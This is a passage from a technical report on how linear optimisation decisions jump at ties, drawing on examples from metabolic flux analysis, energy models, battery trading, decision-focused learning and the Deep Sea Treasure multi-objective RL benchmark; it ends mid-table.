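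*Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) shows how this could mislead a manager. In its six-month production plan, the solver gives first-month demand a shadow price of −24.18, which a manager could take to mean that each extra unit of demand would reduce total cost by 24.18. But the figure applies only when demand falls. If demand rises by more than 12%, total cost is higher than before.

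Dimény and Koltai cite *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* (Jansen, de Jong, Roos and Terlaky, 1997) as one of many papers showing that misread sensitivity reports lead to bad management decisions. The usual report gives the range over which one basis stays optimal. They argue that managers need the range over which the best value changes at a constant rate, which does not depend on the basis. For A's weight in the oxygen example, that range runs from 1 upwards. *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011) shows how to do the analysis correctly. At a tie, the best value has one slope for a rise in a weight and another for a fall, so a correct report has to give both.

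### Finding the range of each flux

Even a correct sensitivity report does not describe the tied plans. Biologists explore them with flux variability analysis, which works like the search for near-optimal energy plans. They constrain growth to its maximum, or to at least a stated fraction of it, and then find the smallest and largest values each flux can take, one flux at a time.

In the two-route cell with equal weights, if growth is fixed at its maximum of 10, route A can range from 2 to 8, but the nutrient intake must be exactly 10. If growth only has to reach 90% of the maximum, route A can range from 1 to 8 and the intake from 9 to 10.

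Mahadevan and Schilling applied the method to iJE660a, an early model of the common laboratory bacterium *Escherichia coli*, growing on glucose, lactate or acetate. The model was genome-scale, meaning its builders tried to include every reaction for which the bacterium has genes.

Reed and Palsson (2004), in *Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States*, studied a larger model with 931 internal reactions. They simulated growth under 136 conditions and listed up to 500 tied solutions for each, 56,756 in total. The solutions used 294 reactions on average. An average of 49 fluxes per condition could vary without reducing growth, many of them in central metabolism, which includes the breakdown of sugar.

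What the cell exchanges with its surroundings almost never varied between tied solutions. It varied only for growth without oxygen on two related nutrients, adenosine and deoxyadenosine. The model therefore predicts what the cell takes in and gives off much more definitely than what happens inside it.

Listing solutions was less informative than calculating ranges. For the 88 conditions with oxygen, the first 150 solutions were enough to show which fluxes could vary, but for some nutrients even 500 solutions understated how much they could vary. Flux variability analysis finds the full range of all 931 fluxes with 1,862 small linear programs. But as in the energy models, the ranges do not show which combinations of fluxes are possible.

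A complete list of tied vertices can be enormous. *Interplay between Constraints, Objectives, and Optimality for Genome-Scale Stoichiometric Models* reports up to 120 million of them for a later *E. coli* model, iAF1260, growing on glucose. A few small parts of the network account for all the variation. Independent choices multiply, so 27 choices between two routes would produce 134 million combinations. The count also depends on how modellers write the problem. It was much lower when the researchers did not split each reversible reaction into a forward and a backward one.

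### Exact ties and nearly optimal growth

Many studies set the growth constraint below the maximum. A recent study of fruit flies, *Modeling tissue-specific Drosophila metabolism identifies high sugar diet-induced metabolic dysregulation in muscle*, requires 90% of the best objective value, because slightly suboptimal fluxes are also biologically plausible. Mahadevan and Schilling similarly point out that a living cell may fall well short of the optimum, whereas engineers usually want a solution very close to it.

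A lower threshold mixes exact ties with plans that are merely close to the best. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Metabolic Network in the Hyperthermophilic Archaeon*, which models the heat-loving microbe *Sulfolobus solfataricus*, uses a threshold of 95% to show that a slight change in required growth can greatly affect how much the fluxes vary. *Escher-FBA*, a paper on a web application for exploring these models, gives an example from a small *E. coli* model. With growth held slightly below its maximum, one of the main steps in breaking down glucose can have a flux between 15.44 and 16.68 millimoles per hour for each gram of dry cells. The flux through a side route called the glyoxylate shunt can range from 0 to 2.64. These ranges alone do not show how much of the variation would remain at maximum growth.

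San Román, Cancela and Acerenza (2014), in *Source and regulation of flux variability in Escherichia coli*, separated three sources of variation in a genome-scale model: internal fluxes, exchanges with the environment, and growth. For realistic supplies of glucose, oxygen and ammonia, only variation in growth was significant. In their model, the bacterium therefore gains much flexibility only by growing more slowly than it could.

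A model can have millions of tied optimal vertices that differ only in minor reactions. The number of vertices depends on how many independent choices there are, while the total variation depends on how much flux each choice can move.

Ties can still matter for predictions about particular reactions, because a reaction with no flux in one optimal solution may be active in another. Someone who looks at only one solution might wrongly conclude that a cell growing at its maximum rate never uses that reaction.

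### What the software returns at a tie

The simplex method moves between vertices, so at a tie it returns one of the tied vertices. In the two-route cell, this is (8, 2) or (2, 8), depending on the method's starting point and rules. An interior-point method, also called a barrier method, approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set. At a tie it usually settles somewhere in the middle of the tied solutions, which here would be (5, 5) because the two routes are interchangeable. Many solvers then run a further step called crossover, which moves the answer to a vertex.

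In *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, Bröchin and colleagues (2024) compared interior-point solutions with and without crossover in energy models of Bangalore, the United Kingdom and Europe. Total costs were almost identical, but the plans without crossover often had twice as many non-zero quantities. In one Bangalore model, the plan without crossover generated more electricity at a central site and sent it to other places, which generated less of their own.

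Ties caused only some of the extra non-zero quantities. An interior-point method also stops just short of the boundary, which leaves tiny positive values for quantities that should be zero. Rounding removes most of these, but Bröchin and colleagues still found many extra non-zero quantities afterwards. They consider the plans from crossover easier to interpret, because a reader may assume that every technology in a plan is necessary. But they say the more varied plans might be more realistic. Crossover also tripled the solving time in some of their models.

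A very small extra term in the objective can break a tie. If the objective for the two-route cell is a + b + 0.001a, the best plan is (8, 2). If the last term is −0.001a instead, the best plan becomes (2, 8). In exact arithmetic, a term a million times smaller would give the same result. The maximum growth rate hardly changes, but six units of nutrient move from one route to the other.

In practice, an extra term can be too small for a solver to handle reliably. The solver Gurobi, for example, checks constraints to a default tolerance of one in a million. The Bangalore model included a small artificial carbon cost for every technology to discourage unused capacity. In one version these costs were close to zero, so very different plans cost almost the same, and the interior-point method failed every time. Slightly raising the cost of electricity transmission solved the problem.

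### Choosing a tie-breaker on purpose

Modellers can avoid having to choose how small the extra term should be by optimising in two stages. They first find the maximum growth rate, then fix growth at that rate and optimise something else. The second objective only breaks ties, so it cannot reduce growth.

One common choice is to minimise the sum of all fluxes. This assumes that a cell should not make more enzyme than it needs and that a smaller flux needs less enzyme. *Manually curated genome-scale reconstruction of the metabolic network of Bacillus megaterium DSM319* uses this rule to find the most plausible solution. If route A in the small example takes one reaction and route B takes three, the rule sends as much flux as possible through A and gives (8, 2).

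The total flux is also linear once the modeller has split each reversible reaction in two, so the rule has the same weakness as the original objective. If both routes take the same number of reactions, the tie remains. If the modeller adds two steps to A and removes two from B, the answer jumps to (2, 8). The rule also gives a unit of flux the same weight in every reaction, although some enzymes are larger or slower than others.

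Another choice is to minimise the squared distance from a reference set of fluxes. This objective is curved, so its answer is unique and moves continuously as the reference changes. Minimisation of metabolic adjustment (MOMA) uses it to predict what happens when researchers delete a gene. MOMA selects the fluxes closest to those of the original strain from those the mutant can still achieve, without requiring the mutant to grow as fast as possible.

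The reference, however, often comes from flux balance analysis and may be one of many tied solutions. Mahadevan and Schilling point out that MOMA's unique answer can then depend on which solution was arbitrarily chosen. Suppose a deletion disables route A. If the reference is (8, 2) and distance counts only the two routes, the nearest achievable point is (0, 2), and predicted growth is 2. If the reference is (2, 8), the nearest point is (0, 8), and predicted growth is 8. If the distance also counted growth and nutrient intake, the growth predictions would be closer, at 7.3 and 8. MOMA's curved objective does not remove the tie in flux balance analysis, but modellers can avoid the problem by using measured fluxes from the original strain as the reference, if they have them.

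Evidence that cells maximise growth does not show which tie-breaker is right. Mahadevan and Schilling cite experiments in which flux balance analysis correctly predicted the growth and by-products of *E. coli*, and the outcome when slow-growing laboratory strains evolved. But tied solutions nearly always have the same growth and the same exchanges with the environment, so distinguishing between them requires evidence from inside the cell.

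Reed and Palsson compared their tied solutions with what biologists knew about gene regulation. They found 66 groups of reactions that were always active together in the optimal solutions. In 68% of these groups, the cell regulates most of the genes together. Measurements of gene activity gave weaker support, with a statistically significant correlation in only 18 of the 66 groups. These results suggest that the optimal solutions reflect some real structure, but they do not show which solution a cell uses.

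The best-known evidence for least total flux comes from *E. coli* strains that had evolved to grow faster. Lewis and colleagues reported in 2010 that these strains used genes in the predicted efficient solutions more and other genes less, though gene activity is only an indirect measure of flux. In 2002, Segrè, Vitkup and Church compared the predictions of MOMA and flux balance analysis with fluxes measured in *E. coli* that lacked the enzyme pyruvate kinase. MOMA matched the measurements better.

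The two rules suit different situations. A strain that has evolved under constant conditions for many generations has had time to lose wasteful reactions, while a newly created mutant still has the regulation of its parent strain.

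## Battery trading and the loss averaged over many decisions

Many companies solve the same linear program every day with new weights, and they care more about their average loss than their worst one. The average loss can be second-order in the forecast error even when the objective and constraints are linear. This is the strongest reason to think linear objectives are less fragile than the jumps in the best choice suggest.

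A company that trades with a battery buys electricity when the price is low, stores it, and sells it when the price is high. Each day the company forecasts 24 hourly prices and solves a linear program to decide how much to charge and discharge in each hour. The prices are the weights in the objective, and the battery's power and capacity limit the choices.

### Choosing between two hours

Suppose the battery holds one megawatt-hour, and the operator must sell all of it at either 6 p.m. or 7 p.m. The price at 6 minus the price at 7 is equally likely to be anything between −$1 and $1. The operator's forecast of this difference is always too high by ε.

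The operator picks the wrong hour only if the true difference lies between −ε and 0, which happens on a fraction ε/2 of days. The loss on those days ranges from 0 to ε and averages ε/2. The average loss over all days is therefore (ε/2) × (ε/2) = ε²/4.

If ε is 10 cents, the operator is wrong on 5% of days and loses an average of 5 cents on each of those days, or about 91 cents a year. An operator who lost the full 10 cents every day would lose $36.50 a year. Halving the forecast error would cut the average daily loss by three quarters, because mistakes would be half as frequent and half as expensive.

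This works whether or not the errors cancel out. The forecast in the example is too high every day, and errors of the same size with random signs would give the same average loss.

A wider spread of price differences lowers the average loss, much as greater curvature does in a curved objective. With curvature m, the second-order bound is e²/(2m), so an average loss of ε²/4 corresponds to m = 2. If the price difference instead ranged from −$10 to $10, a tenth as many days would fall near the tie, and the average loss would be ε²/40.

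### The same law for any polytope

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove a general version. Let the true weights q vary from case to case with a smooth density p(q), and let the forecast be q + εh(q), where h(q) is a smooth, bounded function that describes the pattern of errors. For small ε,

average loss ≈ (ε²/2) × Σ ∫ p(q) × ‖d‖ × b(q)²

The sum is over all pairs of adjacent vertices, and the integral is over the wall, the set of weights where the two vertices tie for best. ‖d‖ is the length of the edge between the two vertices, and b(q) is the component of h(q) perpendicular to the wall.

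The formula comes from adding up the losses near one wall.

1. If the true weights are at distance t from the wall, choosing the wrong one of the two vertices costs ‖d‖ × t.
2. The error changes the choice only if it points towards the wall and t is less than ε|b|.
3. Adding up t from 0 to ε|b| gives the area of a triangle, ε²b²/2. Multiplying by the edge length and the density gives the wall's contribution.

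Places where three or more regions meet add little to the average loss. The share of cases within about ε of such a place is proportional to ε², and the loss in each of those cases is at most proportional to ε, so they add at most a term proportional to ε³.

According to the formula, the average loss grows only in proportion to the length of the jump. Errors parallel to a wall cause no loss. For example, if the operator forecasts both evening prices $20 too high, the better hour still looks better.

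Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested the quadratic law on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, using two million random weight vectors and errors from 1/2 down to 1/512. A quadratic law gives a slope of 2 when loss is plotted against error on logarithmic scales, and the estimated slopes were between 1.980 and 2.016. At the smallest error, the measured coefficients differed from the formula by 0.84% to 2.75%. The loss followed the quadratic law less closely as the errors grew. These tests used artificial distributions that satisfy the theorem's conditions, so they check the mathematics but not whether real prices behave this way.

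### Which forecasts are worth improving

The same preprint applies the formula to a battery that can store 4 megawatt-hours and charge or discharge at 1 megawatt. The battery loses 5% of the energy when charging and 5% when discharging, and each megawatt-hour charged or discharged costs $5. The preprint uses hourly day-ahead prices from a Californian trading hub.

In the experiment, the operator uses a program to generate price scenarios and optimises against their average. More scenarios make the average less noisy, but the operator can generate only 480 in total, or ten per case if they are split evenly. The operator must decide how to divide them among the cases.

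Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues added two kinds of artificial noise with the same total variance to the real prices. A common shift moved all 24 prices up or down together by about $1.88. A peak shift raised evening prices by about $3.04 and lowered early-morning prices by about $2.53, or did the reverse.

Suppose the battery buys one megawatt-hour in the early morning and sells what remains, about 0.9 megawatt-hours, in the evening. The common shift changes the profit on this trade by 18 cents, but the peak shift changes it by $5.27. Noise like the peak shift is therefore much more likely to change which plan is best.

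The rule gives each case a number of scenarios proportional to the square root of how strongly its noise affects the loss. Suppose two cases have noise effects of 9 and 1 and share 20 scenarios. With ten each, the loss is proportional to 9/10 + 1/10 = 1. With the rule's split of 15 and 5, it is proportional to 9/15 + 1/5 = 0.8.

In the battery experiment, the rule assigned most of the scenarios to cases with the peak shift. Regret averaged over 500 runs was 30.8% lower than when every case got the same number of scenarios. For comparison, if noise in half the cases had no effect, moving all their scenarios to the other half would reduce the loss by 50%. The result supports using the rule to decide where accuracy matters, but the experiment does not test whether a real trader's losses are quadratic.

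Applying the rule requires estimating the coefficient, which is hard because all the curvature lies exactly on the ties, where real prices almost never fall. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues therefore add a small quadratic penalty to the linear program and calculate how fast the smoothed decision moves as the weights change. As the penalty shrinks, the average of this rate over many cases approaches the correct coefficient. The penalty is only for measuring the curvature, and the battery's schedule still comes from the linear program.

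### When many cases lie near a tie

The average loss is small only if few cases lie close to a tie. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, express this as a margin condition. Let Δ be the gap in true value between the best vertex and the best vertex that does not tie with it. The condition is that, for some constants c and α,

probability that 0 < Δ ≤ δ is at most (cδ)^α, for every δ > 0

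If forecast errors change the gap between two vertices by at most ε, they can cause a mistake only when Δ is at most ε, and the resulting loss is at most ε. The average loss is therefore at most proportional to ε^(1+α). The table shows the bounds for c = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| α | Largest share of cases with a gap of up to 0.01 | Bound on average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.001 |
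| 1 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.000001 |

The usual value is 1, which gives the quadratic law. Liu and colleagues explain this value by noting that all ties lie on a finite number of flat surfaces. If the weights have a continuous density on a ball, the probability that they fall within a distance b of a tie is therefore at most proportional to b. If every gap is larger than some fixed amount, sufficiently small errors cause no loss.

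The margin condition excludes exact ties, because both choices are then equally good. Near-ties matter because a small error can lead to the worse choice. Suppose the 7 p.m. price is exactly 5 cents higher than the 6 p.m. price on half of all days. On those days, an operator who overestimates the 6 p.m. price by 4 cents loses nothing, but one who overestimates it by 6 cents loses 5 cents each time.

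For any fixed distribution of weights, the share of cases within ε of a tie, but not exactly tied, falls to zero as ε does. The average loss therefore shrinks faster than the error once the error is small enough, but this may require errors much smaller than any real forecaster can achieve.

### Adversaries, large errors and wrong models

An adversary who controls only the forecast errors does little damage. In the two-hour example, suppose the adversary sees the true price difference each day and can shift the forecast by up to ε in either direction. The operator then makes a mistake whenever the difference is smaller than ε, and the average loss doubles to ε²/2, which is still second-order. To make the operator lose almost ε every day, the adversary must also control the prices and keep the difference just below ε.

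Large errors are a more common problem. If the forecast difference is always at least $1 too high, the operator always sells at 6 p.m. and loses an average of 25 cents a day, no less than with no forecast. The quadratic law can also understate the loss if few cases lie right beside a tie but many lie slightly farther away, because the average loss rises sharply once errors are large enough to change the choice in those cases.

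Averaging over many decisions does not help when the model has the wrong form, as in the two-project budget. If the battery's own sales lower the price, splitting a sale between two hours can be best. On every day when it is, an operator whose linear program treats prices as fixed earns less than it could.

### Protecting a single decision

Someone who makes a decision only once cannot average the loss over many decisions. The expected loss may be tiny, but the actual loss can be as large as the first-order bound allows.

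In *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) offer a guarantee for the individual decision. They score past forecasts with SPO+, a measure other researchers developed for training forecasting models. The score is at least the regret plus twice the amount by which the forecast favoured the chosen vertex over the truly best one.

Suppose the method gives a limit of $10 on the score, and the scores of at least 95% of new cases should fall within it. Today's forecast puts the chosen plan $3 ahead of the next-best vertex. If the choice is wrong, the truly best vertex must have trailed by at least $3 in the forecast. The regret is then at most 10 − 2 × 3 = $4. With a forecast lead of $5 or more, the limit on regret is zero.

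The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones. It also covers 95% of cases overall, not 95% of each kind of case, so failures could cluster on days with unusual prices.

When the limit is too high, Zhao and colleagues choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret over all the weights that the score allows. This plan can be a mixture of vertices. They tested the method on a knapsack problem, where the task is to fill a limited capacity with the most valuable items and fractions are allowed. The 95th percentile of regret fell by 9.1%, and the average of the worst 5% fell by 13.1%. When they restricted the plan to single vertices, the method changed just 10% of the original decisions.

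### Feasible sets with round boundaries

A curved feasible set can protect every decision from small changes in the objective, not just the average over many decisions. Some equipment has curved limits, such as a battery's inverter, which supplies both real power, which carries energy, and reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage. The sum of their squares must stay below a fixed limit, so the feasible set is a disc.

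At the start of the report, changing the weights from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) moved the best point on a disc of radius 5 by only 0.05. The regret from using the wrong one of these weight vectors is about 0.00035, compared with 0.06 on the polygon. For a disc of radius r, true weights of length L and a small error e across their direction, the loss is approximately

r × e² / (2L)

This is the second-order bound with m = L/r, where the curvature comes from the boundary because the linear objective has none. A larger disc has a flatter boundary, so the bound is weaker.

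The protection also disappears when the weights are close to zero. If the true weights are (0.01, 0) and the planner uses (−0.01, 0), the choice moves 10 units to the opposite side of the disc and the loss is 0.1. When both weights are zero, every point of the disc is equally good.

### Following the leader

Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, study what this means for a learner with no forecast. The learner follows the leader, which means making the choice each day that would have been best over all previous days. Total regret here is the difference between the learner's total result and that of the best single choice repeated every day, which is known only afterwards.

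On a polytope, total regret is at most a constant times the number of times the leader changes. Suppose each day's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a single vertex is best for that distribution's mean. The running average soon settles well inside that vertex's optimality region, so the leader stops changing. Expected total regret therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of days.

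A round set does slightly worse than one with corners under these conditions. The leader moves a little every day because each new observation changes the running average. The loss on day t is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total grows like the logarithm of the number of days. Corners help here because small changes in the average don't change the choice.

Total regret is much lower on the round set when an adversary chooses the weights. Huang and colleagues prove that it still grows only logarithmically there, as long as the running average of the weights stays away from zero. Their bound is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature of the boundary, so it gives no guarantee on a polytope.

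In the two-hour example, their worst-case sequence starts with the 6 p.m. price 90 cents higher on the first day. The 7 p.m. price is $1 higher on the second day, the 6 p.m. price is $1 higher on the third, and the two keep alternating. From the second day on, the hour with the better record always has the lower price. After a year, the operator is about $182 behind someone who always sold at 6 p.m.

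Regularisation prevents this. With a suitable quadratic penalty, the learner divides the sale when past results are nearly tied, and total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of days. But the penalty slows learning when the data are easy. In simulations of 2,500 rounds on an ellipsoid, following the leader had much lower regret without the penalty when the random weights had a clear average direction. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts how much it relies on each of the two learners according to their results, and it performed nearly as well as the better one in each setting.

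Changes of region also matter when the objective consists of several linear pieces. In *Polyhedral Instability Governs Regret in Online Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that regret depends on how often the best choice moves to a different linear piece, not on how far it moves. Their theory assumes that the pieces stay fixed and that the learner sees the whole objective after each round. They simulated route-finding on grids with up to 705,432 possible paths. Regret followed the predicted curve, although they fitted the curve's height separately for each grid size.

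### Predicting prices or training on decisions

As in the two-project budget, a battery operator with past data can either fit the price forecasts and then optimise, or train the forecasting model to lead to good decisions. Training for decisions has an advantage when the model has the wrong form, but Hu and colleagues show that fitting the forecasts first can be much better when the form is right.

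In the simplest example, a weight equals an observed quantity x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the decision can be anything from −1 to 1. The analyst models the weight as x − θ, where the correct θ is 0. A wrong θ causes mistakes only when x lies between 0 and θ, and the average loss is θ²/2.

With n observations, ordinary regression estimates θ with a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so the average loss shrinks like 1/n. When Hu and colleagues instead chose the θ whose decisions gave the lowest objective value on the data, the loss shrank only like 1/n^(2/3). Two values of θ that lie between the same two neighbouring observations of x lead to identical decisions on the data, so this method cannot distinguish between them. Regression also uses the size of each observed weight.

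In a route-finding problem with 40 road segments, regression did better than training on decisions when the model was correct or flexible enough to approximate the truth. Training on decisions did better when the model was too simple, but its regret could still be high.

### Why decisions give no gradient

Training on decisions is also difficult in practice. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is regret, there is usually no such direction, because a small change in a forecast leaves the decision the same and the slope of the regret is zero. Where two decisions tie under the forecast, the regret jumps and has no slope.

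The quadratic law, θ²/2, has a slope wherever θ is not zero because it describes an average over a continuous range of cases. With 1,000 days of training data, the average regret is instead an average of 1,000 step functions, so it is flat between its steps.

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a single decision w between 0 and 1, whose cost is y × w. For a battery, w could be the share of a charging cycle to run and y the net cost of a full cycle. Suppose the true cost is $4, so the best choice is not to run the cycle. If a model forecasts any negative cost, meaning a profit, the operator runs the whole cycle and loses $4.

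A common remedy is to add a quadratic term, (μ/2)w², to the cost during training. With μ = 6, the decision changes gradually as the forecast goes from −6 to 0, so the regret has a slope in that range. But for any forecast below −6, the solution to the smoothed problem is still the full cycle, and the slope is zero. A larger μ widens the sloping range, but a very large μ keeps w near zero for almost any forecast.

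Researchers therefore often replace regret with a surrogate loss, which has a slope even where the decision does not change. In this example, the SPO+ loss is 4 − 2ŷ for forecasts ŷ below 2 and zero for those above. A contrastive loss, which compares the chosen decision with the one that is actually best, is 4 − ŷ for negative forecasts and zero for positive ones.

| Forecast cost | Regret | Slope of regret | Slope after smoothing, μ = 6 | Slope of SPO+ loss | Slope of contrastive loss |
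|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −3 | 4 | 0 | −0.67 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both surrogates push the forecast up whenever it leads to the wrong decision. The SPO+ loss keeps pushing until the forecast reaches 2, half the true cost, which leaves a margin between the forecast and the tie. The contrastive loss stops once the decision is correct, so a small later error can reverse it. Mandi and colleagues show that adding quadratic smoothing to the contrastive loss restores the push near the tie.

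Tests of these methods covered shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems. Training on a surrogate consistently gave lower regret on new cases than training directly on smoothed regret. The contrastive loss with a fast approximate solver performed about as well as the best existing methods, often in a third of the training time. The tests used linear models to forecast nonlinear relationships, which favours training on decisions over ordinary regression.

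A logarithmic penalty near the constraints, random noise in the forecasts, or an entropy bonus like those used in training language models can also provide a slope. In their experiments, Mandi and colleagues use smoothing only during training. The finished model's forecasts go into the original problem, so the decisions still jump at ties.

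## A treasure-hunting agent with two weighted rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent discovers its options by trial and error, whereas a battery operator knows all the possible schedules in advance. At each step the agent takes an action, its situation (or state) changes, and it receives a number called a reward. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, a small change in the weights can make a very different policy the best one.

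### From weighted rewards to a polytope

Designers often build a reward from several features, such as distance covered and fuel used. Let φₜ be the list of features at step t and w the list of weights, so that the reward at step t is w·φₜ. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum:

expected total reward = E[Σ w·φₜ] = w·E[Σ φₜ]

A policy's value is therefore the weights times its expected feature totals, which some researchers call successor features. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that any reward that depends only on the state can be written as a weighted sum by giving every state its own feature.

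If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and every run ends within a fixed number of steps, the attainable feature totals form a polytope. Each total is a weighted sum of the average number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These averages are bounded because the runs are. They cannot be negative, and the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and end of a run. These constraints are linear, like the balance conditions for a cell's metabolism, so the possible averages form a polytope, and so do their weighted sums.

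Every vertex of this polytope is the outcome of a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. By a standard result, some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single reward, so if a vertex is the only best point for some weights, a deterministic policy that is optimal for those weights must reach it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the attainable outcomes also form a polytope when the agent runs forever and the designer cares about long-run average costs.

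However, a deterministic policy can lie inside the polytope instead of at a vertex, and then no weights make it the only best choice.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced Deep Sea Treasure in 2011 as a test for agents with more than one objective. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 10 columns and 11 rows, and moves one cell at a time. Each step takes 1 unit of time, and the run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. There are ten treasures, one in each column, and the more distant ones are worth more.

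The shortest routes to the treasures give ten outcomes, and none of them is better than another in both treasure and time. Outcomes that no other outcome beats on both measures form a Pareto front.

Suppose the designer gives treasure a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w. A treasure worth T that takes n steps to reach scores wT − (1 − w)n. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, while the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. They tie when 123w = 18(1 − w), which gives w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The table shows the scores just below and just above this weight.

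| Treasure | Steps | Score at w = 0.127 | Score at w = 0.128 | Average treasure from randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.74 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.37 | −2.36 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | −3.98 | −3.98 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.48 | −5.46 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | −5.97 | −5.95 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −5.83 | −5.80 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | −8.30 | −8.26 | 83 |
| 50 | 14 | −5.87 | −5.81 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | −5.44 | −5.35 | 110.3 |
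| 124 | 19 | −0.84 | −0.70 | 124 |

The best choice jumps from the nearest treasure to the farthest, and the eight in between score far lower at both weights. Being on the wrong side of the tie causes little regret, as the first-order bound implies. If the true weight is 0.128 and the designer uses 0.127, the score is 0.048 too low, or about a twentieth of a step.

The last column shows why the intermediate treasures lose. It gives the average treasure the agent would get by choosing randomly between the nearest and farthest treasures, with the odds set so that the average number of steps matches that row. On a graph of treasure against steps, these averages lie on the straight line between the two extremes, and every intermediate treasure lies below it. For example, the treasure at 14 steps is worth 50, but the line there is at 89.8.

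The mixture with the same average number of steps therefore scores higher than the intermediate treasure at any positive treasure weight. No mixture can score higher than the better of its two extremes, so the intermediate treasure scores lower than that extreme.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) found the same pattern in a trained agent. They tried 11 evenly spaced weights, with 400,000 training steps for each, and the agent learned to reach only the treasures worth 1 and 124. They discounted later rewards by 10% per step, which moves the tie to a treasure weight of about 0.30. The two extremes are still the only best choices, so trying more weights would not have helped.

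They compared this with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of unbeaten outcomes for each action instead of a single score. It found nine of the ten outcomes and missed the treasure worth 24. That treasure is no longer on the Pareto front once the discount is applied, because it is then worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46, while the treasure originally worth 16 is worth 6.89 with a penalty of only 6.13.

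### When the trade-off curve bulges outward

With other treasure values, linear weights can select intermediate outcomes. Suppose the two extremes stay the same, but the eight treasures between them are worth 27, 50, 69, 78, 86, 110, 114 and 122. Each extra step adds less treasure than the one before, so the curve bulges above the line between the extremes. All ten outcomes are vertices, and each is best for some range of weights.

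At weights of 0.127 and 0.128, the best choice is now the treasure worth 86, nine steps away. It stays best for weights from about 0.111 to 0.143. Above that, the agent switches to the treasure worth 110, 13 steps away. No switch changes the treasure's value by more than 26 or the number of steps by more than four. The objective is still linear, so the extreme behaviour in the original problem depends on which outcomes are attainable as well as on linearity.

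Finding all the outcomes can still take care, because some are best over a much narrower range of weights than others. Here, the farthest treasure is best for every weight from 0.5 to 1, while the treasure worth 78 is best only between 0.1 and 0.111. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé found a similar imbalance in Bountiful Sea Treasure, a version with higher values and a bulging curve, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method repeatedly splits any interval of weights whose ends lead to different policies, so it spends little time on weights that would give known results.

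*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) used a different set of treasure values and found eight of ten outcomes with linear weights. It predicts that better-chosen weights would find all ten.

Results for "Deep Sea Treasure" are therefore hard to compare unless researchers say which treasure values they used. MO-Gymnasium's version, a standard software implementation, uses a bulging curve by default and offers the original shape as an option.

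### What randomising achieves

Defenders of linear weights can argue that the original problem is not a failure. An agent that takes the treasure worth 50 on every run needs 14 steps each time. If it goes for the farthest treasure on 40% of runs and the nearest on the rest, it still averages about 50 per run but takes only about eight steps on average. Someone who sends out the submarine thousands of times and cares only about the totals has no reason to want an intermediate treasure.

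*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a general form of this defence. If policies can be random, the set of attainable average outcomes is convex, so every point on its Pareto front is optimal for some linear weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, that front is the line between the two extremes.

At a treasure weight of 18/141, all mixtures of the nearest and farthest treasures are tied for optimal, so the weights don't select a particular one. None of these mixtures is optimal at any other weight. A designer who wants the farthest treasure on exactly 40% of runs has to specify that mixture another way, such as by adding a concave term to the objective.

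The agent can carry out the mixture by randomising only its first move, because the nearest treasure is directly below the starting point. More generally, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front* shows that if a designer applies an increasing utility function to K average costs or rewards, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal.

### Average outcomes and single runs

Randomising does not help someone who cares about what happens on each run. Suppose the submarine has air for only 14 steps. The best plan is to take the treasure worth 50 every time. A mixture of the two extremes can also average 14 steps, but the crew runs out of air on the 72% of runs that go to the farthest treasure and brings back a treasure worth 1 on the rest.

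Researchers distinguish two ways to apply a utility function. They can calculate the utility of the average outcome (scalarised expected returns), or calculate the utility of each run and then take the average (expected scalarised returns). Cassimon and colleagues use traffic lights as an example of the first, because the same policy runs many times and the average outcome matters. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the second with a patient who will have a treatment only once and cares about their own result.

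The two criteria agree when utility is linear, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but they can differ greatly when utility is curved. Suppose the utility of an outcome is the natural logarithm of the treasure minus 0.2 for each step.

| Policy | Average treasure | Average steps | Utility of average outcome | Average utility of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
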